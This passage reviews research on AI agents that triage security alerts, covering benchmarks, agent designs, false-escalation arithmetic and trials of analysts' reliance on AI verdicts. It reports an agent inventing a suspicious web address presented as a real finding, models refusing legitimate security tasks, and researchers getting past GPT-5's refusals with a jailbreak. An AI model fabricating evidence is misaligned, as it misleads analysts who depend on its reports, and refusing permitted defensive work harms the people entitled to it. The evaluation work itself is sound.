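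SOCs also choose where the model runs. Alerts contain internal addresses, computer names and employees' names, and an outside model provider would receive whatever the agent reads. The university ran its models on a computer inside the SOC to prevent this. Its main model during the deployment had 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to share one desktop-sized machine with the rest of the system. Lookups on outside reputation services still reveal which suspicious addresses a SOC is checking.

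Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, propose splitting the work between two models. A model at an outside provider only sorts each alert by type of threat, which takes about a quarter of a second. A specialised model on the organisation's own computers then analyses the alert and gives its reasons in three to five short points. The design is meant to reduce the delay, cost and privacy risk of using outside models. The outside model still needs some description of the alert to sort it, so the privacy benefit depends on what that description includes.

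### What the agent knows about the organisation

Without local knowledge, an agent has trouble recognising benign triggers. The university's agent gave an uncertain verdict on the 15 Cloudflare tunnel alerts that analysts closed as benign, because it had no tool for checking how common such tunnels were at the university.

Some of this knowledge can go into the instructions. Analysts at the university could edit the system prompt to change the order of searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. They could also correct the agent during a run. One analyst told it that no website under the university's domain was malicious. That shortcut is useful, but it would lead the agent to overlook a university website that an attacker had taken over.

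In Elastic's system, fixed workflows gather local knowledge before the agents reach a verdict. They fetch detection engineers' instructions for the rule that triggered the alert and the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule. They also check personnel records to see whether the user joined within the past 90 days or will leave within the next 90. An agent without tools looks for patterns in this material and passes its findings to a second agent, which runs searches and reaches the verdict. A third agent writes the summary that analysts read.

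Past cases help only if analysts closed them correctly. Elastic's prompt tells the pattern-finding agent to treat the analyst's reason for closing a case as the truth. If analysts had wrongly dismissed an intruder's first few alerts, the agent would treat those decisions as evidence that the next alert was harmless too.

### Whether analysts can see the evidence

A written report doesn't prove that a search took place. On one tunnel alert, the university's agent named as suspicious a web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The model had made up the address, which looked just like a real finding. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

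The interface showed every search and its raw result, but analysts still hesitated to rely on text, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then changed the tools so that each lookup also opened the relevant web page and took a screenshot. The model could only produce text, so it could not have faked an image. Analysts already used screenshots in their own reports, and they kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 90% of the tickets that followed.

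A screenshot shows what a service returned, but the agent may still have searched for the wrong thing or misread the answer. To catch these errors, the analyst needs the list of searches and enough time to read it.

### Who closes harmless alerts

AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold set by the SOC, without showing them to an analyst. Raising the threshold removes more alerts from the queue, but AACT then also closes more alerts about real attacks. During six months of live use, AACT reduced the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%.

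Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category, to check for mistakes. From this sample, Turcotte and colleagues, two of whom work at Sophos, estimated a false negative rate of 1.36%. The estimate relies on the analysts' judgement, so it does not count attacks they would also have dismissed. The sample also provides new training examples. Sophos excludes AACT's own closures from the training data so that the model does not learn from its own decisions.

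Other products leave the decision to a person. Rapid7 (2025) announced a feature for its InsightIDR SIEM that suggests whether an alert is benign or malicious and explains why. According to Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response uses trained models to classify alerts and recommend a response.

Some companies let customers connect their own agents. Stellar Cyber's *When Your SOC Analyst is Also a Bot* describes a security platform that outside agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The customer's setup then determines how much the agent can do. Banstola and colleagues found little documentation of how commercial SOC agents work beyond marketing material, which makes the agents' safeguards hard to compare.

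At Elastic, an analyst reads the agents' summary and can then click a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case. The pattern-finding agent may later treat those notes as the analyst's own judgement. If the analyst clicked without checking the AI's verdict, that verdict becomes part of the evidence for later verdicts.

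## How often does AI reach the right verdict on its own?

In the most detailed public test of AI triage, agents missed between 3% and 70% of the alerts that came from an attack. All the agents used the same language model and search tools, but the researchers organised and instructed them differently. In other tests, with other models and easier access to the evidence, agents missed about 2% to 15% of attacks. All these figures come from recorded or staged attacks, which made up a much larger share of the alerts than attacks do in a working SOC.

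### The ALERT-BENCH test

Tsegai and colleagues built the test, ALERT-BENCH, from a public recording of a simulated company network under attack. They replayed four days of logs into Wazuh, a free SIEM whose rules raised alerts. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for more evidence and had to dismiss or escalate the alert. The recording identifies the log entries the attack produced, so the researchers could grade each verdict without relying on anyone's opinion.

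Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The attacker searched a web server for hidden directories (126 alerts), scanned a WordPress site for weaknesses (94), scanned for other network services (3) and used the sudo command to gain administrator rights (2). Of the harmless alerts, 433 recorded successful logins to a mail server.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five ran on GPT-4.1.

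| Approach | How the agent works | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 5 per run | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
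| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions and revises | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the paper.)

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts and wrongly escalated only one harmless alert. It also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), at 5,075 per alert. Chain-of-Verification performed worst and used 33,438 tokens per alert.

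The five approaches often missed different alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one approach, so the agents could usually have reached the right verdict with the tools they had. Running all five and escalating anything that any of them flagged would have cut misses to 11.6% of attack alerts, but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

### Why the agents missed attacks

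Like ReAct, Direct-Prompt tended to dismiss alerts after its searches found nothing. It dismissed 80.0% of attack alerts when no search returned any records, compared with 27.6% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts followed an investigation that found no records.

A SOC might not notice the agents' habit of dismissing alerts after finding nothing, because most alerts are harmless. The agents also dismissed 937 harmless alerts this way, so about four in five of all such dismissals were correct.

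Some of these alerts may have been harder, with little related activity to find. But a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the searching itself mattered. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. With one review method, Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. In 74 of those 95 changes, it had retrieved no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. With another method, Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine made the agent more likely to escalate alerts, and false escalations rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification made it less likely to escalate, and the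 number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

The agents also did no more work before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Four of the five, including ReAct, found fewer records before dismissals. Chain-of-Verification, for instance, averaged 1.68 successful searches before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

### How AIDA divides the work

AIDA, the design that Tsegai and colleagues built in response, gives the work to an investigator, a challenger and a judge. All three are the same language model with different instructions and separate conversations. The surrounding software keeps a permanent record of the search results, in which an empty search is distinct from a failed one. Each alert goes through these steps:

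1. The investigator requests up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
2. The challenger receives the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning. It points to evidence against the verdict, or to missing evidence that could change it.
3. The judge gives the final verdict or orders another round, up to a limit of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs evidence of an innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

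One alert in the test concerned a mail account with seven successful logins from one internal address in three minutes. The investigator proposed escalating it because the logins were too close together for a person typing. The challenger replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

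AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, and only 12 were harmless, so it added very little unnecessary work. A perfect analyst would have escalated 18.0%, while the five older approaches escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. AIDA took 12.7 seconds to process each alert, at a cost of about 11 cents, on average. At that price, processing the 13,764 daily alerts left for people at the Illinois centre would cost about $1,500 a day.

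The challenger and the judge contributed less to this improvement than the design suggests. The judge overruled the investigator on 31 alerts, each time dismissing an alert that the investigator had wrongly escalated. Together with the challenger, it reduced false escalations from 43 to 12, but the investigator had already cut the misses to seven, and the judge corrected none of those. In a separate trial on 300 of the alerts, the investigator alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Its precision was 90.9%, compared with 98.0% for the full system, but it used less than a fifth of the tokens.

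An investigator working alone is much like a ReAct agent with better instructions. AIDA's instructions say that dismissing an alert is the higher-stakes decision and tell the investigator to try other searches when one finds nothing. They also warn that the text of a scanning alert may be the only evidence. These instructions probably explain much of the improvement, although the software that tidied the search results may have helped too.

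### One attack and two rules

Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts. One matches any request that gets an error in the 400 range, such as "page not found", and the other matches repeated errors of this kind from one source. Neither rule raised any harmless alerts in the sample, so a playbook that escalated only alerts from these two rules would have missed five attack alerts and made no false escalations, which is better than AIDA on both counts.

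No ordinary company could use that playbook, because broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors. But in this sample, any agent told to take signs of scanning seriously had a large advantage. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. They kept those alerts out of the test, but they came from the same network and attack as the test alerts.

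AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts and one of the two sudo alerts from the other two stages of the attack. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, and some may have been impossible to judge from their text alone. Three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number.

Results were somewhat reassuring on a second recording from the same collection, which contains a different attack. The intruder installed a hidden control page on a web server, cracked passwords and stole data. Of the 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. With only 20 attack alerts, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. In the one miss, the investigator searched for a web path that occurred only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissal,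 and the challenger and judge agreed.

The choice of model mattered as much as the design. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for a SOC to run on its own computer, matched GPT-4.1's recall and precision on the 300 alerts. Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, caught only 9.3% of the attack alerts.

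### Missed alerts and missed attacks

These percentages are based on individual alerts, but escalating a few alerts can be enough to expose an intruder, as it would have been in the database break-in at the Illinois centre. All 225 attack alerts in the main test came from one campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so every approach caught the only attack in that test.

Many attacks give a SOC this kind of second chance. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, staged eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems, and each attack set off between 157 and 2,770 alerts. Suppose an agent misses 40.4% of attack alerts, as Direct-Prompt did, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of missing every alert from an attack is then 0.404 multiplied by itself once for each alert:

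| Alerts from the attack | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 8,600 |

This calculation is too optimistic because real misses are not independent. An agent is likely to make the same mistake on similar alerts, so if a careful intruder sets off three nearly identical ones, the agent may dismiss all three. In ALERT-BENCH, all five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of which came from the WordPress scan.

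It also matters which alerts the agent catches. Strangers scan public web servers all the time, so an analyst who receives an escalated scanning alert may reasonably close it as routine. A sudo alert is more serious, because it means someone already has access to a machine. An agent could therefore catch 97% of attack alerts and still miss the few that show the attack has succeeded.

### SIABench and the gap between models

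ALERT-BENCH's main comparison tested different agent designs with one model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 11 models in one agent. Its benchmark, SIABench, comes from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency and has separate tests for triage and investigation.

The triage test has 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. The researchers took network traffic from two public collections, ran standard detection rules over it and gave the agent each alert with a recording of the traffic. They tried four models on this part.

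| Model | Real attacks caught (of 55) | False alarms recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

The models differed much more on false alarms than on real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, misclassified 34 of the 80 false alarms as real attacks.

GPT-5 missed 5% of real attacks in SIABench, while GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% in the five older designs in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-5 is a newer model, but it also had an easier task, because SIABench's agent had the relevant traffic from the start, whereas many of the ALERT-BENCH failures began with a search that found nothing.

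For the investigation test, the researchers collected 25 incidents with 229 questions from websites that train junior analysts. They reworded questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, instead of asking which address had carried out a port scan, they asked whether there was evidence of a scan and, if so, from where. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and fully solved five. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.0%, often because it repeated the same command until it ran out of turns.

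The stronger models failed mostly because one error led to others. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not answer any later question about it. GPT-5 also rejected some tasks as violations of its usage policy. The researchers got around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's restrictions, but few SOCs would want to depend on one.

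### Newer models and other tests

The best models in SIABench date from 2025, and newer ones have scored higher on a similar test. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 31 questions from a public competition in which players use the Splunk log system to investigate two attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

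These scores probably overstate what the models could do on a new case. The agents received hints after wrong answers, with points deducted, and for 23 of the questions they received background from earlier parts of the investigation. The competition data has been public since 2017, and some models could answer many questions without tools, presumably because the answers were in their training data. Refusals also continued, with Fable 5 declining at some point in 5 of 93 runs.

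Spending more on the investigation made little difference. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. In ALERT-BENCH, the approaches that used the most tokens also did no better than the simplest one.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* compares GPT-4.1 with later models on the same 589 questions, which agents answer by searching 57 tables of security logs. Agents get full credit for the right answer and partial credit for useful steps towards it. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338 out of 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. The five older designs would therefore probably miss fewer attacks in ALERT-BENCH with a current model, although better answers to investigation questions may not carry over fully to triage.

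*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, asks models multiple-choice questions about malware reports and threat intelligence, so despite its name it does not test triage. Cyber Security News reported original scores of about 15% to 28% on malware and 43% to 53% on threat intelligence. More recently, *CT0* reported that a basic Qwen model scored 20.3% on 478 of the malware questions, with an answer counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right set of options. That result is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

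Working out how far an attack has got is a harder problem. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 216 bundles of evidence from staged attacks, asking them to classify each as preparation, execution, a visible result or too little evidence to tell. The best model was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. In one example, a web server's log records a request that tries to read the computer's password file, along with a success code. This proves only that the request arrived. An analyst would need the computer's own records to confirm that the command ran, and the network traffic to confirm that the file's contents went back to the attacker. Analysts have to make the same distinction when deciding whether an escalated alert is urgent.

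In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on 794 cloud incident cases, created from 129 patterns in past incidents. Of these cases, 475 were real attacks. The agent, which ran on an unnamed leading model, caught 97.1% of the attacks but correctly dismissed only 73.4% of the false alarms. The 73.4% figure may be too high, because the paper's results for the four incident types average about 69%. On the real attacks, the agent found 41.9% of the evidence that the company's engineers thought a good investigation should uncover beyond the alert itself.

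Begimher and colleagues compare these results with those of tier 2 analysts, who they say catch about 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those figures are estimates from SOC operations. The analysts did not review the same 794 cases, so the comparison cannot show that the agent is better.

In *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, argues that benchmarks across the field test narrow tasks, while SOC work is continuous, collaborative and full of interruptions. This criticism applies to ALERT-BENCH and SIABench, whose agents judge one alert at a time. SentinelLABS also objects that benchmarks use language models to grade other language models. The triage results from these two benchmarks avoid this problem because the researchers compared each verdict with a known answer.

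### What happens when attacks are rare

Attack alerts made up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample, 41% of SIABench's triage alerts and 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench. In a SOC the share can be far below 1%, and precision falls with the base rate according to this formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false escalation rate × (1 − base rate))

In testing, AIDA escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false escalation rate of 1.17%, and 96.9% of the alerts from attacks. At those rates, in a queue of 10,000 alerts with 10 from attacks, it would escalate about 10 attack alerts and 117 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that come from attacks, would fall from 95% in the test to about 8%. Precision would be about 45% with 100 attack alerts in the queue and below 1% with only one.

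The same calculation makes other results comparable. Each row of this table applies an agent's test results to a queue of 10,000 alerts, 10 of which come from attacks.

| Agent and test | Attack alerts escalated (of 10) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt with GPT-4.1, ALERT-BENCH | 6.0 | 10 |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1, ALERT-BENCH | 9.7 | 117 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SIABench | 9.8 | 874 |
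| Amazon's agent, SIR-Bench | 9.7 | 2,662 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SIABench | 8.5 | 4,246 |

AIDA, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Amazon's agent catch almost the same share of attacks, but Amazon's agent would send analysts more than 20 times as many false escalations as AIDA. The three tests used very different harmless alerts, so the table can't be used to rank the agents. It does show that analysts' workload depends heavily on the false escalation rate, which small tests measure poorly. GPT-5 made no false escalations among SIABench's 80 false alarms, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or about 370 alerts in this queue. AIDA's false escalations could range from roughly 67 to 204 through chance alone.

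A queue with 117 false escalations could still be a great improvement. Analysts would have about 127 alerts to investigate instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, those 127 would take about 21 hours. But about 12 in every 13 would be harmless, and analysts might come to doubt the real ones, as the staff at Target may have done.

The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. ALERT-BENCH counts scanning, and by that definition at least 27% of the alerts at the Illinois centre came from attacks. Most of AIDA's escalations there would be correct, but AIDA would send analysts thousands of scanning alerts a day. If only successful attacks count, the base rate was 0.01%, and almost every escalation would be false. A SOC has to decide whether it wants an agent to find scanning or only successful attacks before it can say how accurate the agent is.

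An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many attacks a system misses. Simbian, a security vendor, told SecurityBrief that its system achieves 95% accuracy in customers' live environments. At that rate, it would give 500 wrong verdicts in a queue of 10,000 alerts. If 10 of the 10,000 alerts were attacks, the system could catch all 10 and falsely escalate 500 harmless alerts, or miss all 10 and falsely escalate 490.

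## Do analysts decide better with AI advice, and do they catch its mistakes?

Analysts usually work faster with AI advice and often reach more correct verdicts, but they miss many attacks that the AI has called harmless. In a Microsoft trial, professional analysts who saw the AI call a malicious email harmless missed the attack 46% of the time, while analysts who worked without AI missed 17%.

Researchers call it over-reliance or automation bias when people accept AI output that they would have found to be wrong if they had checked it themselves. Few experiments have tested this in security staff, and employees of companies that sell security products ran most of those.

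### How Microsoft tested its phishing agent

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing a password, opening malware or sending money. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious messages, and a large company can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. Someone in the SOC has to check them, although most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this job. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company.

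Each analyst judged 25 emails and was in one of three randomly assigned groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Information from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Its verdict and a short explanation |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the Aware group | None, and no mention of AI |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The analysts could read each email's full text and headers, open its attachments in a safe form and see screenshots of the pages it linked to. Those who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correctly identified malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one, because missing an attack costs a company more.

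The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted some errors. To make a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and replaced its explanation with the one the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one.

Each set of 25 emails included one malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The agent therefore seemed to catch four of the five attacks, and four of its five malicious verdicts were right, so its recall and precision were both 80%. Bono says this is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples. He told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

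### More attacks found per minute

The best-known result is that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if they read only the emails the agent flagged as malicious. The commercial product works that way and closes the rest itself. In the trial, the analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the gain afterwards from their work on the flagged ones.

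The gain depends on how many of the reported emails are malicious and how accurate the agent is.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's recall and precision | Attacks found per minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from not reading "harmless" emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

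Bono calls the last row the pessimistic case. The second row may be closest to normal use, because it combines the share of malicious emails in the random sample with the accuracy Microsoft measured on larger samples.

Most of the gain came from analysts opening fewer harmless emails. If 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst who reads them in random order opens about eight and a half for every attack. If a perfect agent removes the harmless ones, every email the analyst opens is an attack. A trained classifier or a good set of rules could produce much of the same gain if it sorted the emails equally well. By comparing the Aware and Blind groups, Bono estimated that 13% to 22% of the gain came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

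The formula for attacks found per minute includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that flagged only half of the attacks would get the same score as an equally precise one that flagged them all, because analysts would also have a shorter list to read. The figure of 6.5 therefore measures how well the product saves time, not how many attacks get through.

Bono measured missed attacks separately. The control group caught 79% of attacks. With a perfect agent, analysts who read only the flagged emails would have caught 88%. With an 80% agent, they would have caught 70%, but adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the difference from the control group to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Bono infers that the time savings do not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to establish that. One of its stated aims was to find out whether the share of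 attacks caught would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8.

### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

The next table gives the share of emails that analysts judged correctly. The control group saw no AI verdicts, so its figures indicate how hard the same kinds of email were to judge without them.

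| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, so they did not simply accept verdicts that an email was malicious. Their total time did not change significantly.

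Verdicts of "harmless" had a much larger effect. Correct ones prevented many false alarms, because the control group wrongly called about a third of ordinary harmless emails malicious, but incorrect ones led more analysts to miss attacks that most could have found. Each analyst saw one such attack email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people missing it in the Aware group, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group.

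A malicious verdict gives an analyst something to look for, such as a strange link, while a harmless verdict is a reason to move on. That would explain the difference, although Bono did not test this explanation. The AI agents in the ALERT-BENCH test had a similar weakness and mostly searched less before dismissing an alert than before escalating it.

It was also reasonable for analysts to trust the AI most of the time when it called an email harmless. They had heard that 95% of these verdicts were right, and opening every email to check would have slowed them down when their pay depended partly on speed.

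The 46% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the wrongly cleared email always came after the five flagged ones in the Aware group, when analysts may have been more tired or less alert, but could come anywhere in the control group. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, without the AI's verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. The paper gives only the Aware and control figures. Second, the planted errors may differ from real ones. An agent's real misses are likely to be unusually deceptive emails, which people might miss more than 17% of the time even without AI.

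### Should people read the emails an agent calls harmless?

Bono concludes that it is better to let the AI agent close the emails it judges harmless and have analysts concentrate on the flagged ones. Analysts who can see a harmless verdict usually agree with it, so their review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an AI system's recommendations, but trained analysts in this study approved almost half of the wrong dismissals they saw. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first. The control group, which did not see a verdict, caught 83% of the same kind of email, which suggests that people could provide a much better check if they worked the same way.

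Suppose a company receives 500 reported emails, of which 100 are malicious, and its agent has a recall and precision of 80%. The agent flags 100 emails, 80 of them malicious. The other 400 contain the 20 attacks it missed. Recall then depends on who reads what:

- If analysts read only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the real attacks, recall is 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%.
- If they also read the rest and can see the verdicts, they catch 54% of the missed attacks. Recall rises to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54, or about 81%.
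- If they read the rest without seeing the verdicts, they catch 83% of the missed attacks. Recall rises to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.83, or about 87%.

Extra reading also produces false alarms, which the trial's figures make it possible to estimate.

| Emails that people read | Emails read | Attacks caught (of 100) | Harmless emails called malicious (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged emails only | 100 | 70 | 11 |
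| All emails, verdicts visible | 500 | 81 | 64 |
| All emails, verdicts hidden on the unflagged ones | 500 | 87 | 144 |

These totals combine averages from different groups. The 88% and 54% come from the Aware group and the 83% from the control group, and nobody in the trial worked under the third arrangement. Its real recall could be lower, because analysts might read emails less carefully if they knew an agent had already cleared them, even with the verdicts hidden, and because only 1 in 20 of those emails would be malicious.

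Reviewing the unflagged emails with the verdicts visible finds about 11 more attacks, but it takes a lot of reading, about 37 emails for each one. Hiding the verdicts reduces that to 24 but more than doubles the number of false alarms. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed phishing email can do, and the answer may differ for alerts about an intruder who already controls a server. A SOC could also review only a sample of what the agent closes.

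In this calculation, analysts would also wrongly dismiss about 10 of the 80 attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. They would correctly clear about 9 of the 20 harmless emails it had flagged, so their check would remove roughly as many real attacks as false alarms. Analysts in a company's own SOC might do better, because they know the company's suppliers and can ask the recipient whether a message was expected.

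All of these figures rest on very few emails, only 11 of them malicious, and Bono used 10 of those 11 to create his false negatives. Testing more analysts makes the averages for those emails more precise, but different emails could give different results. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, and says this did not change the overall findings.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites randomised trials and studies of live operations as evidence of its security agents' value. Even so, the paper reports the result least favourable to human oversight of the product, in enough detail for readers to reach a different conclusion.

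### The Cloud Security Alliance's test of Dropzone

The second large experiment with security staff tested an agent from the company Dropzone AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compares people who investigated two alerts using the agent with people who investigated them by hand. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body that publishes security guidance and runs training.

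In July and August 2025, a study randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles to work with or without Dropzone, an AI agent. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The other concerned a burst of failed logins, a possible sign that someone was trying stolen passwords. The group without Dropzone used Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary security tools. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported that people with the agent were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second.

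The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives the underlying scores as 97% with AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% with AI and 81% without it on the second. Those are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The larger figures may measure something else. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions", but elsewhere Dropzone AI presents them as the chance of reaching the correct conclusion.

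The agent also seems to have helped people stay thorough. Between the first alert and the second, a score based on seven key investigative steps fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. The Alliance attributes the smaller drop to resistance to fatigue. But two alerts leave little time for fatigue to build up, and the second may have been less suited to manual work.

Dropzone's role is not entirely clear. The Alliance says that its own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone, a corporate member that "supports the project", had no influence on the content. Dropzone calls the study both a partnership and independent. The wording suggests that Dropzone paid for some of the work, but neither organisation gives an amount.

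The test provides little evidence about first-line triage or about whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes. Both alerts had already passed triage and reached tier 2, so the test did not include the harmless alerts that fill most of a tier 1 queue. The published results do not separate cases where the agent was right from cases where it was wrong. Someone can accept a wrong answer and feel no more confident than usual, so Virtualization Review is wrong to treat the two groups' similar confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, as a sign that people did not rely on the AI too much.

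Participants liked the agent, and 94% said they viewed AI more positively afterwards. Dropzone calls them "skeptical" analysts on one page, but the company also reports that they had rated AI 8.6 out of 10 before they started.

### Microsoft's earlier studies of an assistant

Before it sold triage agents, Microsoft tested an assistant then called Copilot for Security, which summarised incidents, explained attackers' scripts and suggested responses. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials run between October 2023 and January 2024, one with 149 security novices and the other with 147 experienced professionals. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open, and language models have improved greatly since then.

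| Result with the assistant | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score on multiple-choice questions | 35% higher | 7% higher |
| Time needed for the same quality of work | 26% less | 23% less |
| Time needed to choose a response | 19% less (could be chance) | 26% more |
| Key facts in a written summary (of 15) | 10.6, up from 5.9 | 7.0, up from 4.7 |

The assistant raised the novices' scores far more, which is unsurprising because they had more room to improve. Edelman and colleagues say the tasks closely matched the assistant's features, so the gains in real work would probably be smaller. The novices' result also depended on how the researchers cleaned the data. Slides in *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) report an improvement of 44% rather than 35%.

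The summaries are weaker evidence than the test scores. People could paste in the assistant's text, and the language model that graded the summaries counted correct facts without checking for unsupported claims, so invented facts would not have lowered a score.

Novices also overestimated how much time the assistant saved them. They thought it had saved 38 minutes, but the measured difference was 5 minutes. Part of the gap arose because some people without the assistant finished quickly by giving up early. Still, a SOC that asks its analysts how much time a tool saves may get an answer several times too high.

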